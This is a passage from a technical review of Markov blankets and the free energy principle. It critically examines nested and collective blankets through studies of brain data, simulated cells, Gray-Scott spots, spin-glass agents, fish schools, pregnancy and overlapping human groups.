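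Other results depended less on the procedure. Activity oscillated faster at the back of the brain than at the front, which agrees with earlier theory and measurements. Anatomical studies suggest that the density of connections falls exponentially with distance, so the estimated influences were expected to do the same, but a power law described them better.

A more basic weakness of the study as evidence for nested blankets is that the blankets contain almost everything. Friston and colleagues gave each of the 57 particles a single interior state, so at least 967 of the 1,024 patches, or 94%, were boundary. The first particle had one interior state, 29 active states and 44 sensory states. At the lowest level, every patch counted as a sensory state, with no interior. The final particle's eight interior and 24 sensory states were all the states left from the level below, so its blanket was trivial,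 with no part of the brain outside it.

Friston and colleagues also calculated the higher levels from the lowest one and left estimating the couplings afresh at each level for later work. Their study shows that the procedure can run on real data and produce plausible-looking regions, but they did not test whether the slow patterns at levels 2 to 4 still screen anything off.

### Three conditions for a collective blanket

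De Vries states more exactly when a group of agents with blankets counts as one agent. He is interested in robots, which engineers could build out of smaller agents if the same theory applied at every level. He gives three conditions:

- **Coupling only through blankets.** Agents influence each other through their blanket states and the medium between them, never directly from interior to interior.
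- **Separation of timescales.** Events within each agent happen faster than the influences between agents, so the group has slow collective variables.
- **A collective steady state.** The probabilities of the group's states, together with those of its surroundings, stay constant over time.

The first condition is supposed to provide the blanket, the second to provide the coarse description, and the third to provide the interpretation of the group as minimising free energy.

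To construct the collective blanket, de Vries divides each agent's blanket states and surroundings into inward-facing and outward-facing ones. Inward-facing states carry influences between members, and outward-facing states deal with the world beyond the group. With external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ, as before, an influence from agent i to agent j follows the route

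$$\mu_i \to a_i^{\text{in}} \to \eta_i^{\text{in}} \leftrightarrow \eta_j^{\text{in}} \to s_j^{\text{in}} \to \mu_j,$$

and the states of the group are

$$\begin{aligned} s_{\text{group}} &= \{s_i^{\text{out}}\}, & a_{\text{group}} &= \{a_i^{\text{out}}\}, \\ \eta_{\text{group}} &= \{\eta_i^{\text{out}}\}, & \mu_{\text{group}} &= \{\mu_i,\ s_i^{\text{in}},\ a_i^{\text{in}},\ \eta_i^{\text{in}}\}. \end{aligned}$$

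Everything that faces inwards, including the medium between the agents, becomes part of the group's interior. Any member can contribute part of its own boundary to the group's, whereas in the organ wrapped in epithelium, some cells form the boundary and others lie wholly inside.

The third condition is a real restriction, because stable members can form an unstable group. Suppose two cells each return to zero on their own but excite each other:

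$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + k x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + k x_1.$$

Their sum changes at a rate of k − 1 times itself, so it grows without limit when k is greater than 1. The linear brain model has the same problem. Its final particle includes a pattern that grows exponentially, so the fitted model has no steady state at the top level. Friston and colleagues attribute this growth to their approximation and say it could not continue in a real brain.

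The second condition can also be demanding. De Vries gives the example of a team of robot footballers who signal to each other when they are ready for a pass. A player has only hundreds of milliseconds to choose between passing and shooting, so a teammate's signal has to take effect about as fast as the player's own deliberations. He calls the team a schematic application of the conditions and does not claim to have derived them for football.

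### A receptor that faces both ways

The division into inward and outward states assumes that no state is both. Suppose two cells touch, and cell 1 releases a signal, $a_1^{\text{in}}$, directed at cell 2. Cell 2 has a receptor, $s_2^{\text{out}}$, that detects a nutrient in the surrounding fluid but also responds to the signal.

In the earlier example of two adjacent cells, such a receptor is sensory for its own cell but not for the pair. The assignment still includes it among the pair's sensory states and places the signal that drives it in the pair's interior.

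This is more than a problem with labels. The signal and the nutrient are both causes of the receptor's state, like the smoke and the failing battery that can each set off an alarm. Let the signal a and the nutrient η be independent, each with variance 1, and let the receptor's reading be

$$s = a + \eta + \text{noise},$$

with noise of variance 1. Given the reading, a high signal implies a low nutrient level. The two have a partial correlation of −1/2 and share 0.21 bits, although they shared nothing before. Conditioning on the supposed blanket has made the pair's interior and exterior dependent.

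De Vries's first condition excludes this case if an influence can follow only the route he describes, because that route always ends at an inward-facing sensor. The theory then doesn't allow for a receptor that responds to both a neighbour and the surroundings. Yet his robot footballers seem to have such sensors. He lists the camera among a player's outward-facing sensors and observed gestures of teammates among the inward-facing ones, but a robot would ordinarily see a gesture with its camera, and a teammate's raised arm can hide the ball from that camera.

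We can repair the assignment by keeping the signal in the pair's blanket. The signal qualifies as an active state because the exterior does not influence it, and active states may influence sensory ones. The remaining interior does not influence the receptor directly, and once we know the signal, the remaining interior gives no further information about the nutrient. Pearl's blanket includes the other parents of a system's children for the same reason.

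The same repair applies to any other inward-facing state that influences an outward-facing sensor. For example, if cell 2 has a second receptor that responds only to cell 1 and adjusts the first receptor's sensitivity, the second receptor must also stay in the pair's blanket. It is a sensory state of cell 2, but it becomes an active state of the pair because the outside doesn't influence it.

When two systems such as cells merge, only sensory states can lose their role. The pair's exterior is part of each cell's exterior, so if a cell's exterior does not influence one of its active states, neither does the pair's. But the pair's interior includes states that were outside one of the cells, and these may influence that cell's sensory states. In the overlap of two systems, the interior shrinks and the exterior grows, so only active states can lose their role.

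After this repair, the group's boundary no longer consists only of states that face outwards, since the signal acts on nothing outside the pair. If every active state must affect the exterior, as the stricter definition in *On Bayesian Mechanics* suggests, the signal doesn't qualify as active. The boundary can also retain much of the group's internal communication. In a football team where every player's gestures reach a teammate's camera, all the gestures have to stay in the team's blanket. A group that communicates through the same senses it uses to observe the world therefore has a larger boundary than the assignment implies.

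### The medium between the cells

Even if every receptor faces only one way, there may be a leak between the members. The assignment makes the fluid between two cells, $\eta^{\text{in}}$, part of the pair's interior and the fluid around them, $\eta^{\text{out}}$, its exterior. If the gap between the cells is open, molecules diffuse between the two fluids, so the interior and exterior influence each other without going through either cell's membrane.

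Suppose the concentration outside the pair has variance 1, and the concentration in the gap equals it plus independent noise of variance 1. Each cell has one outward-facing receptor that measures the outside concentration, also with independent noise of variance 1. Without conditioning, the two concentrations share 0.5 bits of information. Given both receptors' readings, they still share 0.21 bits. More accurate receptors would reduce this, but only by measuring the outside concentration more precisely, not by blocking the diffusion.

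The medium between the cells must therefore have no direct exchange with the medium outside. De Vries's three conditions do not include this requirement. He says the first condition, which restricts how agents influence each other, ensures that the outward-facing states screen the group's interior from its exterior. But he defines the inward and outward parts of the medium by what they do for the agents, and two bodies of fluid that serve different purposes can still mix.

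Some tissues come close to satisfying it. In an epithelium, tight junctions largely seal the gaps between neighbouring cells. Where there is no seal, we could add the fluid at the mouth of the gap to the pair's blanket. A single layer of fluid would screen the two sides from each other, but it would be neither sensory nor active, because both the interior and the exterior influence it. Two layers would solve this. The outer layer exchanges molecules with the outside and with the inner layer, so it is sensory, while the inner layer exchanges them with the gap and with the outer layer, so it is active. The equations of motion then have the right form, but part of the boundary is fluid that belongs to neither cell.

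We could also treat all the fluid as exterior. Every membrane state that touches the gap then returns to the pair's blanket, which is just the two original membranes combined. The two interiors can affect each other only through the exterior.

An open football pitch has nothing equivalent even to the layers of fluid. De Vries counts the passing lanes between teammates as inward-facing and the positions of opponents as outward-facing. But an opponent can step into a passing lane at any point along it, which directly changes the team's supposed interior.

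## Simulations of nested blankets and of groups as agents

Kirchhoff and colleagues left open whether blankets of blankets form by themselves. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, used simulated cells to try to show that they can. Each "cell" simply moves, releases signals and senses them, and the simulation does not model the chemistry of real cells.

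### Sixteen cells that expect a boundary

In the first simulation, sixteen cells move on a flat surface. Each can release three chemicals, one for each role it might play in the group: internal, active or sensory. The signals fade exponentially with distance. A cell senses its own output and the total reaching it from the others, and it has to infer its role.

All the cells start with the same expectations about what each role involves:

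| Role of the cell | Cells whose signals it expects to sense |
|---|---|
| Internal | Internal and active |
| Active | Internal, active and sensory |
| Sensory | Active and sensory |

The cell "expects" something here only in the sense that its equations contain a predicted value. It reduces the squared difference between predicted and sensed signals, which is essentially its free energy in this model. It can do this by revising the probability it gives to each role, changing what it releases, or moving.

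The cells settled into layers, with an internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the rim. Palacios and colleagues had not specified where the cells should go or how many should take each role, but they had given every cell the expectation that internal and sensory cells do not sense each other. Because signals fade over distance, putting active cells between the two is an obvious way to satisfy that expectation. The simulation therefore shows that cells can build a boundary from local rules that describe one, but not that they would do so without such rules. Palacios and colleagues claim only that free energy minimisation is enough given "the right sort of generative model", which they suppose natural selection supplies.

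Changing how quickly the signals fade, or how readily the cells move, alters the final arrangement and can produce more than one internal cell. The effect of the starting positions is less clear. Palacios and colleagues first report that random differences in these positions do not matter, but later say that the behaviour is sensitive to initial conditions and that cells starting too far from the final arrangement may never form a boundary. Both statements could be true if the random differences were small. The published runs show only the last stage of the process, so they are better evidence that the layers are stable than that they can assemble from scratch.

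The simulation also has no environment outside the sixteen cells, so the sensory cells on the rim have nothing beyond the group to sense. If all the active and sensory cells count as the blanket, no exterior remains. Palacios and colleagues accept that a blanket at one scale presupposes a stable context at the next, which they say leads to an infinite regress.

A proper blanket is still possible if the active cells alone separate the internal cell from the sensory ones. Palacios and colleagues claim this independence, but infer it from the layout and the limited range of the signals and report no statistical test. The signals fade exponentially, so they never reach zero. A signal of strength 1 still has a strength of 0.05 three units away, about 150 times the standard deviation of the noise in the simulated sensors. Internal and sensory cells can therefore influence each other directly, although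 their expectations include no such influence.

### Sixteen groups of sixteen

The second simulation represents 256 cells in sixteen groups of sixteen. Each cell now has to infer both its own role within its group and its group's role among the groups. The expectations in the table apply at both levels. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated the cells of only one group and replaced each of the other fifteen with an average, assuming that those groups behaved like the first.

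The cells inferred their own roles almost immediately. They took much longer to agree on the role of their group, and some were unsure until the last step. This difference in speed fits de Vries's condition that events within members should be faster than events between them. The simulated group became an active one, and the sixteen groups formed the same three layers as the cells in the first simulation.

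The result is weaker as evidence for nested blankets. Palacios and colleagues decided in advance which cells belonged to which group, and the averaged groups have no simulated interiors. In the simulated group, every cell, including those that become internal, receives the other groups' signals and contributes to the group's own signal. The group's interior therefore interacts with the other groups without going through the layers around it. The simulation shows cells settling on a role for their group, but it does not show a blanket of blankets, which would require all influence between the group's interior and the outside to pass through the group's blanket.

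### Why missing influences are not enough

Even if we repaired the simulation by setting the weak influences to exactly zero, we might not be able to identify the blankets from the sparse pattern of influences that remained. This method can fail even in a system of three variables.

Let a blanket variable b influence one variable outside the system, η, and one inside it, μ:

$$\dot b = -b + \omega_b, \qquad \dot\eta = -\eta + b + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot\mu = -\mu + b + \omega_\mu.$$

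The noise terms are independent and equally strong, scaled so that b has variance 1 at steady state. Then η and μ each have variance 3/2, and every pair of variables has covariance 1/2. Conditioning on b reduces the covariance of η and μ to 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and their variances to 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. They still have a partial correlation of 1/5, although neither influences the other.

This is because η and μ respond to b gradually, so both depend on its past values, which its present value doesn't determine. If we knew the whole history of b, only the independent noise in η and μ would remain uncertain. The system therefore has a blanket over paths, in Da Costa's sense, but not over momentary states.

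The momentary blanket returns if the influences are symmetric. Let η and μ push back on b as strongly as it pushes on them, and let b decay three times as fast to keep the system stable:

$$\dot b = -3b + \eta + \mu + \omega_b, \qquad \dot\eta = -\eta + b + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot\mu = -\mu + b + \omega_\mu.$$

The precision matrix then has the same zeros as the matrix of influences, so η and μ are independent given b.

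Symmetric influences like these put a system in thermodynamic equilibrium, where every change happens as often as its reverse. The probability of a state then depends on its energy E. If no term in the energy involves both interior and exterior, we have

$$p(\mu, b, \eta) \propto e^{-E_1(\mu, b)}\, e^{-E_2(b, \eta)},$$

which is a product with only b in common, so b screens the two sides off from each other. Living things are not in equilibrium, because they use energy to keep themselves going. For them, sparse coupling needs help from further assumptions, such as the restrictions that Friston and colleagues place on how a system's states circulate.

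### Two models out of equilibrium

In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested how serious this problem is. Aguilera, Buckley and two others had already found that sparse linear systems lack a steady-state blanket for most parameter values. Friston replied that linear models describe living systems poorly and that his principle is about systems out of equilibrium. The new paper therefore examines two nonlinear models that are out of equilibrium.

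The first model consists of two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. One variable from each system links it to the other, and these two variables form the supposed blanket. Friston and colleagues had found a blanket in this model after approximating its distribution by a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues estimated the distribution from ten million trajectories, dividing the range of each variable into 25 bins, and found that the two sides still shared information given the blanket. With six variables, this method produces about 244 million bins, far more than the number of trajectories, so the estimate could be biased. But the same method found almost no shared information for two unconnected Lorenz systems, which suggests that bias does not explain the result. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier paper, which claimed a blanket only for the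 Gaussian approximation.

The second model is easier to analyse because its probabilities can be calculated exactly. It has six spins that change one at a time, like those of the Ising model, but two spins can influence each other by different amounts. With equal influences, the information shared across the blanket was exactly zero. In ten thousand systems with random unequal influences, this shared information tended to rise with entropy production, which measures how different a process looks when run backwards. The rise was especially clear near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

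In another reply to the linear work, Heins and Da Costa argued that blankets may appear in systems with many variables and local interactions. Their argument assumes that the system's energy is a quadratic function. The two models have only six variables each, so they do not refute the argument. Aguilera and colleagues call the effect of high dimension speculative and suggest testing larger systems. Heins is also an author of that paper, so the disagreement isn't simply between defenders and critics.

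### Hierarchies inferred from coupling alone

Friston's procedure for dividing up the brain builds its hierarchy from estimated couplings. Most of the links it found run in both directions, but that is generally not enough for a steady-state blanket, because the two directions can differ in strength. A researcher who wants to claim that the present activity of some patches screens off the present activity of others has to test that claim or justify the extra assumptions needed to infer it from the couplings.

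If each variable has its own independent noise, we can apply Pearl's rule to the couplings to find blankets over histories, treating each variable's history as a single variable. We can then combine these blankets using the union and intersection formulas, provided that the distribution over histories satisfies the intersection rule where the formulas require it. But we can't use the formulas for momentary states if the two systems have no proper blankets over those states.

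Some supporters of the free energy principle accept the distinction. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) say that systems with the required pattern of influences do not generally have blankets at steady state, and that the blanket applies to paths.

But even their version needs another condition. Their equations allow the interior z and the environment s to influence the same boundary variable b, for example through

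$$\dot b = -b + s + z + \omega_b.$$

Suppose s and z are independent and we know the history of b. If b rose more than usual and we then learn that s was low, z was probably high. This is the same problem as with the receptor that faces both ways, except that it involves histories instead of momentary states. The boundary is guaranteed to screen off the interior from the environment only if it divides into variables that only the environment influences and variables that only the interior influences, like Friston's sensory and active states.

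### Spots that reproduce

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested for blankets in a system that was not designed to have them. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spread over a surface. Molecules of the second chemical turn the first into more of themselves. If u and v are the concentrations of the two,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u \nabla^2 u - uv^2 + F(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v \nabla^2 v + uv^2 - (F+k)v.$$

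The terms with ∇² describe diffusion. The reaction consumes the first chemical at the rate uv² and produces the second at the same rate. F sets the supply of the first chemical, and F + k sets the removal of the second. For suitable parameter values, the second chemical forms round spots that grow, stretch and divide. The spots compete for the first chemical, and some disappear.

Pearson used the average of v in a spot's core as the interior, the average in a ring around it as the exterior, and the net flow of each chemical across the edge as the blanket. The study tested three conditions from Friston's work.

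The blanket should change slowly compared with the states it separates. A typical spot moves only about 3% of its radius in the time the chemicals take to relax towards their background state. But the flows across its edge change at least as fast as the exterior, so it remains unsettled whether the strict form of this condition holds.

The exchange should also have a direction, like the difference between sensory and active states. In all of the roughly 96,000 observations of spots, the first chemical flowed in and the second flowed out. This is weak evidence, because Pearson identified spots by a high concentration of the second chemical, and diffusion carries chemicals from high to low concentration.

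Conditional independence is the decisive requirement, and it failed. The interior and exterior had a correlation of −0.24, which fell only to −0.19 after conditioning on a linear summary of the flows. A measure that also detects nonlinear dependence gave a worse result:

| Known variables | Information shared by interior and exterior (nats; 1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| Flows across the edge | 0.130 |
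| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flows therefore made the two sides more dependent. Pearson's explanation also applies to the alarm and its two causes. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside, so once we know the flow, learning one concentration tells us about the other. The concentration at the edge is a better blanket, but conditioning on it removed only a fifth of the shared information.

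The failure could come from summarising the blanket or from observing it at a single instant. It does not come from summarising the interior and exterior, at least if we hold the boundary fixed, because this cannot create dependence between two sides that a blanket separates. For a fixed curve around a spot, the full history of both concentrations at every point on the curve determines how the inside develops from its starting state, but Pearson's edge variables are only two numbers at one moment.

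A thicker boundary does work. Pearson conditioned on the flows and on summaries of a band around each spot, then measured what the interior still shared with the region beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson did the same for disks placed where there were no spots.

| Information still shared (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
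| Disks without spots | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation error. A band about as thick as a spot's radius is enough to screen off the spot. But an arbitrary disk needs an even thinner band, so having such a blanket doesn't distinguish a spot from any other part of the surface. The test supports the idea that local interactions produce blankets of some thickness, but counts against using those blankets to decide which things are organisms.

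The study gives less direct evidence about what happens when one spot becomes two. The correlation between interior and exterior given the flows is only about −0.10 in the youngest third of spots and roughly four times as strong in older ones, so the dependence builds up with age and a new spot does not simply inherit it. When Pearson used another method to separate touching spots, the pairs it recovered were an exception to the main result, because conditioning on the flows cut their already small dependence by more than half, from 0.039 to 0.017 nats.

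The band's thickness may also cause difficulty just after division, when the two daughters are less than a radius apart and a band around one contains much of the other. Each daughter is then largely inside the other's blanket rather than its exterior. A single band around the pair can still screen both off from the rest of the surface, much as one did for their parent. The daughters may therefore share a boundary for some time before each has its own, although Pearson's tests don't measure this.

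Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots and averaged it over 689 divisions. The free energy rose before division, fell sharply afterwards and rose again in the daughters. A simple measure of how much a spot's shape differed from the average shape followed almost the same curve. The free energy curve does not show that the spots infer anything about their surroundings, because Pearson chose the statistical model that defines the free energy and could have calculated it in the same way whether or not they do.

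### Finding boundaries that move

The spots also move, like the crab on the beach. Beck and Ramstead designed an algorithm for finding moving objects. At each moment, it labels each observed element as part of the environment, an object's boundary or an object's interior. As a flame burns along a fuse, its elements can change while the label "flame" moves with it.

Beck and Ramstead recognise that the definition of a blanket cannot determine which objects to pick out, because far too many moving blankets satisfy it. They add a preference for simplicity, by which the best labels are those that let a few large-scale variables describe the whole system. This preference might exclude the half-liver and kidney, which the definition allows.

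The algorithm assumes a few hidden variables for the environment, s, and a few for each object's boundary, $b_n$, and interior, $z_n$. It repeats these steps:

1. Estimate each element's label at every moment, given the current estimates of the hidden variables. An element cannot change directly from interior to environment without passing through the boundary.
2. Estimate the hidden variables, given the labels. The interior of an object may interact only with its own boundary, and the boundary may also interact with the environment.
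3. Revise the rules by which the hidden variables change and produce the observations.

Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the solution with the best score, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.

The first test used a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another. An earlier algorithm with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision. Its second most common solution labelled the still balls as a boundary between the two moving ends. Both descriptions are sensible, so even a preference for simplicity may not yield a unique answer.

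On a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object, with boundaries at its front and back, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs instead labelled the burnt part as the object, but these scored worse. The environment's hidden variable tracked the flame's position better than the flame's interior variable did. On a single Lorenz system, the labels marked two regions of its motion and the transition between them, so the "boundary" was a period in the movement of one point rather than a layer around an object.

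The closest test of nested objects was a simulated cell, in which particles that attracted and repelled each other formed a nucleus inside a membrane. The algorithm could identify up to eleven objects and found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are stages in the same part's development.

The algorithm did not recover the nucleus as an object nested in the cell, and it could not have, because in its model every object interacts with one shared environment and no object can be part of another. The nucleus and membrane are therefore neighbouring objects in the model, and the membrane is not the boundary of a larger one. One could apply the algorithm again to the objects it finds, but the second round would start from summaries of those objects, and whether their boundaries still screened anything off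 would have to be checked separately.

The algorithm also assumes its blanket structure instead of testing it, because it rules out direct interaction between interior and environment from the start. A good fit shows that a description with this structure is useful, but it does not establish conditional independence, particularly since the algorithm allows both sides to influence the same boundary variables. Beck and Ramstead add that the current version is not reliable for prediction, because it treats nonlinear behaviour as noise and soon stops tracking the labels accurately without new data.

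### When a group of agents performs inference

A group that has a boundary might still not be an agent like its members. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Each agent is a spin, pointing up or down, that observes its neighbours. It assumes that their directions all reflect one hidden state, also up or down. Let Δ be the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down. The agent's prior leaning is ζ, and γ measures how much it trusts its neighbours. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hidden state is up is

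$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\zeta + \gamma\Delta)}}.$$

The agent then chooses its direction at random with this probability. If three of its four neighbours point up, it has no prior leaning, and γ is 0.5, then Δ = 2 and the agent points up 88% of the time.

This is the same rule physicists use to simulate the Ising model one spin at a time, with γ as the strength of interaction and ζ as an outside force. Over time, the group therefore visits each arrangement of spins with the probability the Ising model gives it. If someone holds a few agents fixed, the others sample from the distribution conditional on the fixed ones, so the group as a whole performs Bayesian inference with the fixed agents as data. Heins and colleagues derived this result exactly, without fitting anything to simulated behaviour.

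The equivalence holds only if the agents act one at a time. Suppose two agents trust each other almost completely and start in opposite directions. If they take turns, one copies the other and they agree from then on. If they act simultaneously, each copies the other's old direction, and they keep swapping. In the Ising model with this interaction, agreement is far more likely than disagreement, but agents that act simultaneously can keep disagreeing for a long time.

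The agents in each pair must also trust each other equally, because unequal trust produces the unequal influences that destroyed steady-state blankets in Aguilera and colleagues' model. Finally, the simple formula would no longer be guaranteed if each agent assumed that every neighbour had its own hidden state, instead of one state common to all.

Even when the equivalence holds, the group is a different kind of agent from its members. A member acts on what it infers, which changes what its neighbours observe. The group only infers, from data that someone else has fixed. Heins and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the claim that agents made of agents must themselves be active inference agents, at every level. Their group is a counterexample, although other groups could still be active inference agents.

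In *As One and Many*, Waade and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable case, a system in which a population of active inference agents corresponds to a single active inference agent at the group level. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) calls this work empirical and contrasts it with the analytical derivation for spins. One such system can show that this correspondence is possible, but not how common it is.

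### A school of fish that finds the shade

Heins's own study simulates the reverse case, in which a group appears to infer something its members do not. It uses an existing model of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each simulated fish swims faster in brighter light and follows its neighbours, but does not estimate which direction is darker. The school still tracks a moving patch of shade.

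The information is in the differences between the fishes' speeds. If two fish i and j are at positions $x_i$ and $x_j$, then

$$v_i - v_j \approx \kappa\, \theta \cdot (x_i - x_j),$$

where θ is the gradient, pointing towards darker water, and κ is negative because fish slow down in the dark. Two fish reveal the gradient only along the line between them, and a third fish off that line reveals the rest. Heins built a statistical model that combines such differences across several parts of the school into a probability distribution for the gradient. The model then predicts the school's next direction from this distribution and its previous direction.

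For schools of 64 fish, the estimated gradient was almost parallel to the true one at the school's centre, with an average cosine of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). For 256 fish, the average cosine was only 0.54, partly because the true gradient varies across a large school. The model also became overconfident. In schools of 128, the squared errors of its local estimates averaged about three times what its stated uncertainty implied. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the accuracy to almost zero, so the speeds do carry the information.

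The link to behaviour is less secure. Larger schools spent more of their time in the dark, and a line fitted to the model's estimates accounted for about 90% of this variation across seven group sizes. But Heins chose the best of twenty versions of the model using the same simulations that produced the 90% figure. The line's coefficients came from other simulations, so the test was partly independent, but choosing the model this way could still inflate the result. The calculation also uses the true gradient, which no fish has access to. Heins recommends testing the chosen model on new simulations.

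Unlike the spin result, this one does not prove that the group's dynamics carry out the proposed inference. An observer can calculate a good estimate of the gradient from the fish, but that doesn't mean the school itself forms and updates one. Heins proposes a test of the difference. Let s be the state of the school, F its physical change over one step, C a summary of the school that represents its belief, and B the update that Bayesian inference would make to that belief. Then we should find

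$$C(F(s)) \approx B(C(s)).$$

Summarising the school after it moves should give the same result as updating the summary directly. This condition resembles strong lumpability but also requires the summary to change as a belief should. The study does not identify a physical summary that meets both requirements. For now, group-level inference is a description fitted to the school, whose members follow rules that require no inference.

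## Living systems and groups with overlapping boundaries

Palacios and colleagues put each cell in exactly one group in their simulations, and Beck and Ramstead's algorithm assigns each element to one object at a time. Living things are harder to sort this way because two organisms can share a boundary, an animal can use part of its surroundings as a boundary, and a person can belong to two groups, neither of which contains the other.

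### Mother and fetus

*Nested selves* (Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues, 2024) describes pregnancy as one self-organising system nested in another. Two immune systems have to negotiate the exchange of resources and information, which the paper analyses in terms of shared Markov blankets. *The fetus/infant* (Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco, 2026) also treats the placenta as a boundary in this relationship.

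Being nested and sharing a blanket are different relations, but both can hold here. Take a chain of five variables:

world – skin – mother's interior – placenta – fetus's interior

The pregnant body includes everything except the world, and the fetus with its placenta is nested inside it. The surface layer of the pregnant body is the skin and that of the fetus is the placenta, so these two systems share no boundary. There is a shared boundary only when we compare the fetus with the rest of the mother. If the placenta is part of both, the two systems are {skin, mother's interior, placenta} and {placenta, fetus's interior}, which overlap without either containing the other. Each has a small, proper blanket.

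The requirement that each state have a fixed role fails when systems overlap. If a placental state carries a hormone signal from the mother to the fetus, and the fetus doesn't influence it, that state is active for the mother and sensory for the fetus. It is neither for the pregnant body as a whole, because it lies in the interior. Other placental states are neither sensory nor active even for the mother or the fetus alone. Oxygen concentration is an example, because the mother supplies the oxygen and the fetus uses it up, so both interiors influence it.

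The shared layer also includes the wall of the womb and the fluid around the fetus, so a blanket between mother and fetus has to include them along with the placenta. Santaguida and colleagues cite evidence that a mother's movements affect the activity of the fetus, and a sudden movement reaches it through this wall and fluid.

Some biologists and philosophers deny that mother and fetus are two separate systems. They hold that the two do not have separately delineated anatomies, immune systems or physiologies, according to *The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus* (Oxford University Press). They propose treating the pregnant mammal as a "gravida", a transient form in the life cycle.

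As with the half-liver and kidney, the fetus has a proper outer blanket if the pregnant body has one, so the existence of a blanket cannot settle this dispute. Its size is more informative. If only the placenta and womb touch the fetus, its outer blanket is thin. If fetal variables interact directly with variables all over the mother's body, the blanket includes much of the mother, and the demand for a small blanket fails too.

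Santaguida and colleagues add that the pair can count as a higher-order agent, which keeps the relationship stable. In the chain, the pair's boundary consists entirely of the mother's skin. After birth, the infant's skin is also in contact with the world, so the pair's surface layer includes parts of both mother and infant.

### The water boatman's bubble

Kirchhoff and colleagues count the water boatman's air bubble as part of its blanket because the insect needs it. Whether or not that is a good reason, the bubble can be a boundary in two ways. In the chain

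insect's interior – cuticle – bubble – water

the bubble is the outer blanket of the insect's body, and it is also the surface layer of the insect and bubble together. Someone who says that the insect ends at its cuticle and someone who says that it ends at the bubble are describing nested systems, and both can be right. Crossing sets appear when the bubble also belongs to something else. An ecologist who tracks the oxygen in a pond would include the gas in the bubbles, and {bubble, water} crosses {insect's interior, cuticle, bubble}.

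Here, too, fixed roles are the problem, but now the boundary has no role at all. Kirchhoff and colleagues quote an explanation of how the bubble lasts: the insect's breathing lowers the pressure of oxygen in it, so more oxygen diffuses in from the water. Let o be the oxygen level in the bubble, w the level in the water, r the rate at which the insect uses oxygen and k the speed of diffusion. In suitable units,

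$$\dot o = k(w - o) - r.$$

Both the interior and the exterior influence $o$, so it is neither sensory nor active. It also fails to separate the interior from the exterior. Someone who knows the whole history of $o$ can calculate $kw - r$ at every moment, since it equals $\dot o + ko$. If they then learn the insect's breathing rate, they can work out the oxygen level of the water exactly, even if the two were initially independent. Dividing the gas into an inner and an outer layer fixes this, as it did for the fluid between two cells.

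In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark describes human cases of the same kind. While a blind person is using a cane, it marks the limit of what they can sense, but once lost it is another object in their surroundings. Clark also includes the web that a spider builds and then depends on. In all these cases, the boundary can change without any change to the body.

### A person in a family and a firm

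Accounts of nested blankets often extend beyond the single organism. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* goes from cells and organs up to organisations, societies and nations. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* places organisms inside "relational and ecological niches". But people belong to several groups at once, and these groups need not fit inside one another.

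Suppose Ana lives with Ben and their baby, and works with Dev and Eli. The baby deals only with its parents, and Eli deals only with Ana and Dev. Ben also talks to the neighbours, and Dev to customers. The family {Ana, Ben, baby} and the firm {Ana, Dev, Eli} overlap because both include Ana.

We can treat each person as one variable. The family has the surface layer {Ana, Ben} and the baby as its interior, and the firm has the surface layer {Ana, Dev} and Eli as its interior. If we merge the two groups, the surface layer is {Ben, Dev}. Ana was in the surface layer of both groups but is in the interior of the merged group, because everyone she deals with belongs to it. The two original groups share only Ana, who has no interior in this description.

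The blankets seem to work so far, but the example is small and two of its people have no contacts outside the group. In a firm of 100 people who each live with three relatives, everyone has outside contacts, so the surface layer is all 100 employees and there is no interior. The outer blanket includes every customer they deal with and, if no two employees share a household, 300 relatives. Neither boundary meets the demand that a blanket be small. If a group's members also belong to other groups, its boundary is either the whole group or a much larger set of people outside it.

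Ana also can't be classed as either sensory or active for the family, because her baby, who is inside the family, and her colleagues, who are outside it, both influence her. Dividing her into senses, interior and actions doesn't help much, because she hears the baby and the telephone with the same ears.

### A blanket for each process

These cases all start from whole organisms or people. Another approach starts from the processes that keep a living thing going. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take up the definition of autonomy from enactivism, which explains minds by how living things maintain themselves. An autonomous system is a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is *precarious* because it would break down without these relations.

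López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) explain in *A Matter of Time* that each process can have its own blanket. One process enables another when its active states help maintain the sensory states the other needs. When processes enable each other, the whole network maintains itself, and no one has to draw a single boundary around it first.

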